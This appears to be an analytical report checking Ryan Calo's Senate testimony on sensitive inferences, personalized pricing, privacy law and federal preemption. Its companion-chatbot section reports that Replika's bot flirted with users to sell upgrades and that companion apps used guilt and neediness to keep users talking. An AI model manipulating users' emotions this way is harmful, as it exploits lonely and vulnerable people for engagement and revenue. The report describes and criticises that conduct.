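The article is famous for another story, about a father near Minneapolis who complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter baby coupons and later learned that she was pregnant. Duhigg got it from an employee who took part in the conversation. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) collected reasons to doubt that the model had anything to do with the coupons. Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole presented the project in October 2010, pointed out that Target deliberately mixed baby products with other offers, so a mailing from the program should not have alarmed a father.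 The statistician Kaiser Fung thought Target mixed the offers because many of the women who received them were not pregnant. Siegel has a professional interest in defending this kind of analysis, but Fung's point is good regardless.

Calo cited a *Forbes* article about the teenager story in his 2017 essay. In 2024 he left the story out and wrote that companies can determine who is pregnant "as Target did in 2012", which he softened to "reportedly did" at the hearing. The year he gave is the article's, as Pole had already described the model publicly in 2010. The evidence shows that Target tried to infer pregnancy and thought the results worth using, but not that it could reliably tell whether any particular customer was pregnant.

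### What the Twitter researchers predicted

Calo also wrote, incorrectly, that companies can diagnose postpartum depression with 83 percent accuracy from parents' Twitter activity. His source is *Predicting Postpartum Changes in Emotion and Behavior via Social Media* (2013), in which Microsoft researchers De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz did not diagnose anyone.

They found 376 new mothers by searching Twitter for birth announcements, then collected their posts from three months before and three months after the birth. They tracked 33 measures, such as how often a mother posted, how many negative words she used and which pronouns she preferred. For each measure, they trained a separate model to predict whether she would be among those who changed most. The models averaged 71 percent accuracy with only posts from before the birth. Adding posts from the first two or three weeks afterward raised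 accuracy to between 80 and 83 percent, depending on the measure.

The only models to reach 83 percent predicted changes in mothers' use of second- and third-person pronouns. The researchers wrote that they did not focus directly on identifying postpartum depression and did not yet understand how their measures related to it. They had no data on which mothers were depressed.

Even the reported result would look weaker in practice. For a typical measure, the mothers who changed most made up about 16 percent of the sample. On average, the models correctly flagged 87 percent of them but also flagged about 27 percent of the other mothers. Among 1,000 mothers, the models would flag about 139 of the 160 who would change sharply and about 230 of the 840 who would not, so most of the warnings would be false.

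Calo went further in a podcast later that month, *Ryan Calo on Protecting Privacy Amid Advances in AI* (Frazier, Calo and Patja, 2024). He said the researchers had shown that one could infer postpartum depression even when a parent didn't mention her state of mind. But several of the researchers' measures counted emotional words. *Characterizing and Predicting Postpartum Depression from Shared Facebook Data* (2014) would have been a better source. It reports a study of 165 mothers who had shared their Facebook data and reported on their own experiences after the birth.

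Newer research supports Calo's general claim better than either of his examples does. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. About 85 percent of the time, the best model's first guess matched the label human readers had assigned. In early 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to connect pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News to real people. Target had to hire a team of statisticians to build a special model from its baby registry. A general-purpose chatbot can now do much of this analysis, which makes the gap in the law more urgent than it was then.

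### Reed's case for inference

Reed told Senator Vance that he was worried about a rule against sensitive inferences. He had advised the federal health department, where officials discuss how food, internet access and telemedicine affect people's health. He said health agencies need AI to infer who lacks these things, and a blanket ban would hinder that work. He told Senator Budd that Congress should instead ask "what is the demonstrable harm" and use existing enforcement against it.

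Calo wanted inferences to carry the same obligations as collected data, and he had not proposed banning them. Hospitals already handle health data under such obligations. Earlier in the hearing, he had said that his sister, a board member of the Breast Cancer Alliance, had told him to make sure people knew how important it was for AI to find patterns in medical records, and he agreed. On the podcast, he said that inferring sensitive things is fine if people understand what is going on and it benefits them.

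The two men were also closer on harm than they sounded. In his written testimony, Reed accepted that harm could include damage to someone's reputation and unwarranted intrusion, as well as lost money or physical injury. But a law that requires demonstrable harm depends on someone being able to demonstrate it. A shopper who pays $3 more because software detected that she was in a hurry can't know what she would otherwise have paid. Calo has the better argument here, at least for commercial uses. Reed's concern is stronger for public health programs, where asking each person for consent could leave out the people the program is meant to find.

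### From $9.99 to the reservation price

Calo told the senators that stores charge $9.99 because it feels further from $10 than it is. He predicted that with AI, each person will instead pay their reservation price, the most they are willing to pay at a given moment. His example was a parent making dinner and desperately looking for a movie the children can agree on.

Suppose five parents want to rent the same movie, and each extra rental costs the company nothing. The gain is the difference between what a parent would have paid and what they do pay.

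| Reservation price | Payment at one price | Parent's gain | Payment at a personal price | Parent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Does not rent | $0 | $6 | $0 |
| $10 | $9.99 | $0.01 | $10 | $0 |
| $12 | $9.99 | $2.01 | $12 | $0 |
| $15 | $9.99 | $5.01 | $15 | $0 |
| $20 | $9.99 | $10.01 | $20 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$39.96** | **$17.04** | **$63** | **$0** |

Personal pricing brings the company an extra $23.04. Of this, $17.04 comes from the four parents who would have rented anyway, and $6 comes from a parent who would not otherwise have rented. An economist who cares only about total value would approve, because one more family sees the movie. Calo objects to the transfer. He cited the law professor Robert Lande, who argued that Congress passed the early antitrust and consumer protection laws mainly to stop powerful firms from taking wealth unfairly from consumers. Lande was arguing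 against scholars who thought the antitrust laws were about efficiency, and anyone who agrees with those scholars can accept Calo's facts without objecting to the transfer.

The example also assumes that the company can tell exactly what each parent would pay and that no rival offers the movie for $9.99. Calo suggested substituting "AI" for "market power" in Lande's account, but a company that knows what someone would pay still can't charge that much if they can easily buy elsewhere.

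### Calo's articles on manipulation

Calo has worked on this problem for a decade. In 1999, Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" to describe how companies profit from common mental shortcuts, such as misjudging $9.99 as much less than $10. In "Digital Market Manipulation" (2014), Calo argued that companies could now go beyond shared weaknesses and find each person's own, because people increasingly shop through seller-designed systems that record what they do.

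Calo and Alex Rosenblat, a researcher who had studied Uber drivers, applied the idea to ride-hailing in "The Taking Economy" (2017). They argued that ride-hailing companies can use their data and their control of the app against drivers as well as passengers. "Socio-Digital Vulnerability", his 2024 paper with Daniella DiPaola of MIT, extends the argument from prices to relationships, including those with chatbots.

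Calo wrote the first of the three alone and each of the others with one co-author from outside the university. The third claim is therefore based on his own scholarship, not the work of a Lab team.

### Uber, Amazon and later evidence on pricing

Calo's two main pricing examples are weaker than they sound. In one, he wrote that Uber once "studied" whether people would accept higher surge prices when their phone batteries were low, and told Cantwell that it had "experimented" with this. Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, said in a 2016 NPR interview that riders with low batteries were more likely to accept surge pricing, but that Uber did not use this to set prices. Uber had noticed the weakness, but this episode is not good evidence that the company exploited it.

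Calo also cited a 2008 book to say that Amazon had gotten into trouble for charging returning customers more. In 2000, customers compared prices and found that Amazon was charging different amounts for the same DVDs. One saw a price fall after he deleted the cookies that identified him. Amazon said the prices were random tests and gave refunds to almost 7,000 people. It was able to charge loyal customers more without AI, but whether it meant to is disputed.

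Cantwell gave a better example in her written question. Mozilla and Consumers International had found that Tinder charged American users between $4.99 and $26.99 for the same service, and that older people tended to pay more. This is not the same as charging each person the most they would pay, but the price differences were linked to who the customer was.

In January 2025, FTC staff reported on documents from companies that sell pricing tools. The tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements, and the companies had at least 250 clients. The staff used hypothetical examples, so the report shows what sellers could do but not how often they do it. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and its partners had 437 volunteers check grocery prices on Instacart. About three quarters of the items had more than one price at the same time, with differences of up to 23 percent.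 Instacart said the tests were random and did not use personal data, then ended them two weeks later. Investigators have shown that sellers can vary prices between individuals without most people noticing, but their findings do not establish Calo's claim that "even the present" is a world of reservation prices.

New York was the first state to pass a law aimed at the use of personal data to set individual prices. Since November 2025, most businesses that do this there have had to say so next to the price. A federal judge rejected the National Retail Federation's challenge to the law in October 2025.

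By Calo's own standard, disclosure is only part of the solution. When Senator Hickenlooper asked how consumer controls and data minimization fit together, Calo compared them to the rules for milk. Shoppers choose how much fat they want, but the government limits how much arsenic the milk can contain. People should likewise have a say before a company reuses their data, for example to set insurance premiums, and some uses should be off limits even with their consent. The comparison explains well why consent is not enough, but it doesn't settle which uses should be off limits. A rule banning every price based on personal data would also end student discounts and the $6 rental.

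### Companion chatbots

Calo thought the next problem would be software that imitates people. He wrote that thousands of users were confiding in AI "therapists" with few privacy safeguards. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, charged more for a romantic relationship with the bot. Citing the legal scholar Claire Boine, Calo wrote that the bot flirted with users to get them to upgrade. Replika fits his theory better than Uber does because the company designed the product to create an attachment and then charged for it.

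Later research suggests the tactic is common. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye to popular companion apps. In more than a third, the bot's reply used guilt, neediness or hints about what users would miss to keep them talking. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger partly drove the effect, so longer conversations did not mean people were enjoying themselves.

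Governments have begun to act, mostly on safety. Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly for lacking a proper legal basis to process users' data. That September, the FTC opened an inquiry into seven companies, asking among other things how they make money from engagement and what they do with users' conversations. New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell people in certain situations that they are talking to a machine. Neither directly bans the practice Calo described to the Senate, in which a bot flirts with a lonely customer to sell a subscription.

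## Who should make the rules: states, Congress, agencies and platforms

### Privacy rules and innovation

In 2024 Calo told the Senate Commerce Committee that the real threat to innovation was Americans' distrust of new products, not privacy rules. He argued that Americans distrust these products because companies can do almost anything with their customers' data. He had said much the same about drones in 2013 and AR in 2016. In his 2024 written statement, he used email as an example, writing that spam had threatened to make it unusable until Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003.

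Email is a poor example, because spam kept growing for years after the law passed, and inboxes stayed usable mostly because of filters. The Pew survey he cited doesn't show that distrust keeps people from using products either, since people can expect a company to misuse their data and still use its product. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla made a more practical version of the argument. He said people choose Firefox for its privacy, and that at least 140 countries have national privacy laws, so American firms with no standard at home struggle to compete with firms from those countries. But Mozilla uses privacy as a selling point, and its experience may not apply to companies that make their money from data.

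Cruz had argued the opposite a few minutes before Calo spoke. He said that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now nearly 50 percent larger, partly because Congress and the Clinton administration left the early internet alone. He warned that only big technology companies, with their lawyers and lobbyists, would survive European-style rules.

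This comparison is weak evidence about the effects of privacy law. Measured in dollars, the EU's economy was still the larger of the two in 2008, ten years after its first data protection directive took effect. Much of the gap opened later, with the euro crisis and a stronger dollar. Cruz could have cited better evidence. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors after the GDPR took effect, and that Google gained market share as a result. Neither study measures the value of the privacy Europeans gained, but both support Cruz's point about incumbents.

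Morgan Reed and Amba Kak disagreed about whether an American law would do the same. Reed said large companies would be happy with strict rules because they already had permission to use their customers' data. Kak wrote that data minimization would weaken large companies because it would also limit what they do with data from their own services. Who is right depends on how a law treats data that companies already hold, and Reed would be right if it restricted only new collection.

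Cruz also wanted a national standard, but he objected to the American Privacy Rights Act because he thought it gave the FTC too much power and regulated algorithms "under the guise of civil rights". So the two men disagreed mainly about what the law should contain and who should enforce it.

### What the EU had decided

Calo also told the senators that the EU "refuses to certify America as adequate on privacy" and does not let consumer data flow freely between the two economies.

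This was misleading, because the European Commission had adopted an adequacy decision for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework a year and a day before the hearing. An American company that certifies to the Commerce Department that it follows the framework's principles can receive personal data from the EU without further safeguards. Calo was right only in the narrower sense that the decision does not cover the whole country, so companies outside the framework have to rely on other tools, usually standard contracts.

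A consumer privacy law might not resolve the EU's main objection to American privacy protections. The EU's top court struck down two earlier data-transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, mostly because of American government surveillance and the lack of remedies for Europeans. President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that limited intelligence gathering and set up a special court for complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French legislator, challenged the new framework, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed the following month. The judges considered the facts as they stood in 2023, so they did not decide whether President Trump had weakened the safeguards in January 2025, when he removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees surveillance programs.

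### From state experiments to a national law

In 2013 Calo gave the Senate Judiciary Committee two reasons to be careful about federal drone bills. He said the bills were too narrow, because machines that don't fly, such as robots that climb buildings, can also threaten civil liberties. He also saw some benefit in letting states try different rules to find out what worked. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether drones weren't "quintessentially an issue for Federal regulation", Calo answered that he did not know.

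Amie Stepanovich of EPIC was more certain that Congress should act. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that legislators in more than 30 states had introduced drone bills, but that Congress could set a national baseline. She did not want to leave the matter to the courts, because by the time a defendant asks a judge to exclude drone evidence, the police have already violated someone's rights. She shared Calo's worry about narrow laws and asked for one not tied to a particular technology.

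By 2024 Calo had come to agree with Blumenthal. He wrote that regulating an industry spread across the country was "quintessentially the province of the Federal government" and that it was "unrealistic and wasteful" to expect technology companies to follow a patchwork of state laws. He added that laws in some states were little comfort to the millions of people living in the others.

Senator Roger Wicker read the "unrealistic and wasteful" passage back to Calo and asked whether the patchwork wouldn't start again if Congress passed a national law but let California go further. Calo replied that in a perfect world Congress would set a floor and each state could raise it for its own residents. But he thought it very difficult "in this particular context" to run large global systems differently in each state. Wicker turned to Reed, who agreed that a floor would bring the patchwork back. Cantwell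 then said Calo's testimony was clear: "He says you have to have a Federal preemption."

Cantwell's reading went further than his answer. He had named the option he preferred and the practical problem with it, but had not said which mattered more. Her reading is a fair inference from the second half of his answer, but it also suited her, because her bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, with listed exceptions.

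The difference in technology explains part of the shift. A police drone flies over one place, and its operator answers to one state's legislature, so Vermont and Texas can have different rules without much trouble. A website, however, has visitors from every state. Reed gave the example of a shop in Kansas, a state that had no privacy law but bordered two that did. The owner would have to ask customers where they lived before deciding how to treat their data.

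But "unrealistic" was too strong. Nineteen states had passed privacy laws by the time of the hearing, and companies were complying with them, sometimes by giving everyone the rights California required. A better argument against a patchwork of state laws is that it is wasteful. Senator Jerry Moran cited an estimate that compliance could cost businesses $239 billion a year without a federal law.

Calo's two positions are also closer than they look. In 2013 he opposed a federal law about one kind of machine, and in 2024 he supported a federal law about personal data in general. He also recommended the Illinois, California and Washington laws to Congress as models, which is how state experiments are supposed to help. However, he changed his mind about whether states should keep experimenting after Congress acts.

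### Which agency, and with what expertise

As a federal stopgap, Calo proposed that drone operators file privacy plans with the FAA. The requirement would have applied first to police departments and eventually to companies, and the FAA could have withdrawn the license of an operator that ignored its own plan. He credited the idea to a 2012 bill by Representative Ed Markey and a petition from EPIC. Michael Toscano said the FAA should stick to safety, and Senator Al Franken pointed out that the FAA had said it had no expertise on privacy. Calo answered that any agency can gain expertise. The FAA had written to him the month before to ask for advice on privacy at its planned drone test sites.

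The FAA acted on the idea only at the test sites, whose operators it required in November 2013 to publish privacy policies. Three months later it turned down EPIC's petition, and it left privacy out of its 2016 rule for small commercial drones. EPIC sued over both decisions. A federal appeals court dismissed the first case because EPIC had filed too late and the second because EPIC had not shown that the rule harmed it or its members. Meanwhile, the Obama administration brought companies and advocates together to write voluntary guidelines. Calo was probably right that the FAA could have learned about privacy, but its leaders did not want responsibility for it.

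He proposed a different solution in "The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission" (2014), which the Brookings Institution published. He argued that agencies were dealing with robots piecemeal, often without the engineers they needed to do it well. When drivers reported that their Toyotas were accelerating on their own, the Transportation Department had to ask NASA to examine the software. The commission he proposed, which Congress has not created, would be a small group of engineers and other experts who mainly advise agencies, courts and legislators.

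In 2024 he asked for money and staff for existing bodies, along with the return of an old one:

- He told Senator Jacky Rosen that investing in the FTC was the right way to deal with AI scams.
- He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, adequately.
- He wanted Congress to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had advised it on new technology until it cut off the money in 1995. Hearings are important, he wrote, but no substitute for a dedicated staff from several disciplines and acceptable to both parties.

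The OTA proposal is the most interesting of these because it responds to a problem at his own hearings. A senator with five minutes for questions cannot check whether a company diagnosed depression from tweets or whether the EU refused to find American privacy protections adequate, but a permanent staff could. Calo did not mention that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had set up a science and technology team in 2019 to do some of this work. House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart the OTA that year, but the final budget did not include the money.

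Kak and Reed agreed on little else, but both preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating a new one. When Senator Peter Welch asked Kak about his bill for a new commission to oversee digital platforms, she said the FTC and other agencies already had the expertise but needed more resources. Reed thought a new agency would have to hire and grow while the technology was changing. Neither answer would satisfy Cruz, who did not trust the FTC with more power. His side has since taken control of the agency. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. More funding for the FTC would not by itself give Congress or the public the impartial expertise Calo wanted.

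### Small businesses

Welch also asked how to protect privacy without burdening a local florist who does not want to become an IT expert. Calo recommended stricter rules for companies like Google, Meta and Amazon than for small businesses, and help for the small ones. His example was "Start With Security", a series of FTC events at which officials explained what data security they expected from smaller companies. The Tech Policy Lab hosted the Seattle event in 2016, and this is one of the few places in the 2024 testimony where Calo drew on the Lab's work.

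Reed saw a problem with the exemption for small firms in Cantwell's bill, because a business that grows from 10,000 customers to 500,000 suddenly has to comply with everything. He was more worried about a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies over violations. A lawyer could demand $50,000 from a small firm, and the firm would pay because fighting the claim would cost $150,000. Reed accepted that a bipartisan law would probably need some right to sue, with safeguards against such demands. In 2013, Senator Mazie Hirono asked Calo whether people should be able to sue over drones, and he said he was not sure.

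### Platforms and disinformation

The platform immunity that Calo mentioned favorably in 2016 comes mainly from Section 230, a 1996 provision that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. By 2024 he wanted more from platforms. He told Senator Ben Ray Luján in writing that Section 230 allows Congress to require companies to identify disinformation, report on it and spend money on reducing it, because none of these requirements treats the company as a publisher.

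Calo's position on reporting is well supported. A federal judge had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 did not block a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they handle disinformation and hate speech. A duty to reduce disinformation is harder to defend, because a company might be able to comply only by removing posts, which is a publishing decision.

The First Amendment, which Calo did not mention in this answer, turned out to be the bigger obstacle. In September 2024, two months after the hearing, a federal appeals court held that key parts of the California law probably violated the free speech rights of X, formerly Twitter, by making it state opinions on contested subjects. In 2025, California agreed not to enforce those parts.

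Calo did not think platforms could solve disinformation alone. He told Luján that a surprising amount of it comes from people trying to sell dubious products to gullible audiences, and that government should penalize those sellers. He suggested political and economic pressure to counter foreign propaganda. When Cantwell asked about Russian bots, he mentioned California's law requiring some bots to identify themselves, but conceded that Russian operatives would not obey it. States cannot organize international sanctions, which gave him another reason to want federal action.

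Calo was vaguer about who should be responsible for AI systems. Senator Thune asked how the duties of developers, who build them, should differ from those of deployers, who use them. Calo said that good legislation spells out each party's responsibilities, and that he worried about whoever used the tool to exploit consumers, whether that was the platform or one of its customers, but he did not say how their duties should differ. In a more useful written reply to Cantwell, he said that companies offering generative AI to the public should maintain adequate safeguards and respond meaningfully to complaints, which would give a developer some duties even when a customer causes the harm.

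### The Take It Down Act

The clearest overlap between Calo and Cruz was the Take It Down Act, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill against sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. When Cruz asked in writing whether he supported it, Calo answered, "In a word, yes." He also suggested three changes. Trump signed the bill in May 2025, and the enacted text can be set beside them:

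| Calo's suggestion | Enacted law |
|---|---|
| Cover websites that also create and curate content | Partly. The law mainly covers sites for user-generated content, but also those that regularly publish or curate nonconsensual intimate images |
| Deter bad-faith complaints | Barely. A complaint must include a statement of good-faith belief, but the law sets no specific penalty for a false one |
| Require removal within a reasonable time instead of 48 hours | No. The 48-hour limit remains |

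The partial match on coverage does not show that Calo influenced the text. His other two suggestions are linked, because a platform with 48 hours to act and no penalty for false complaints has good reason to remove an image before checking the complaint. The law also protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. Fast removal helps victims because copies of an image spread quickly, but people can also exploit it to get lawful pictures taken down.

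The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the agency asks people to report platforms that miss the deadline. In judging Calo's suggestions, how often people file false complaints will matter as much as how quickly platforms respond to real ones.

### Federal law in late 2026

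Congress has not passed the comprehensive privacy law Calo asked for. The American Privacy Rights Act was already in trouble when he testified, because two weeks earlier a House committee had canceled a session to amend and vote on it. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

House Republicans now have their own bill, the SECURE Data Act. At a hearing in June 2026, its supporters complained that 22 states had passed privacy laws, while critics said the bill would weaken the stronger ones, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, repeated Cruz's argument almost exactly: "We're competing with China to innovate." Supporters called the bill a sensible extension of existing state laws, and critics said it favored companies over consumers, as Law360's *House Panel Spars Over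 Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported. In September, experts expected no federal privacy law to pass this year, according to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026).

Congress has also failed to agree on whether to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another way to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law. EPIC's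 position fits the national baseline that Stepanovich requested on its behalf in 2013, which would leave states free to do more.

The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

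Calo's 2024 testimony gives these proposals only limited support. He wanted one national law because he thought it would protect people in every state, including those with no privacy law. A freeze on state AI laws would spare companies the patchwork of state laws but would not provide that protection. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may change the terms of a deal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible.
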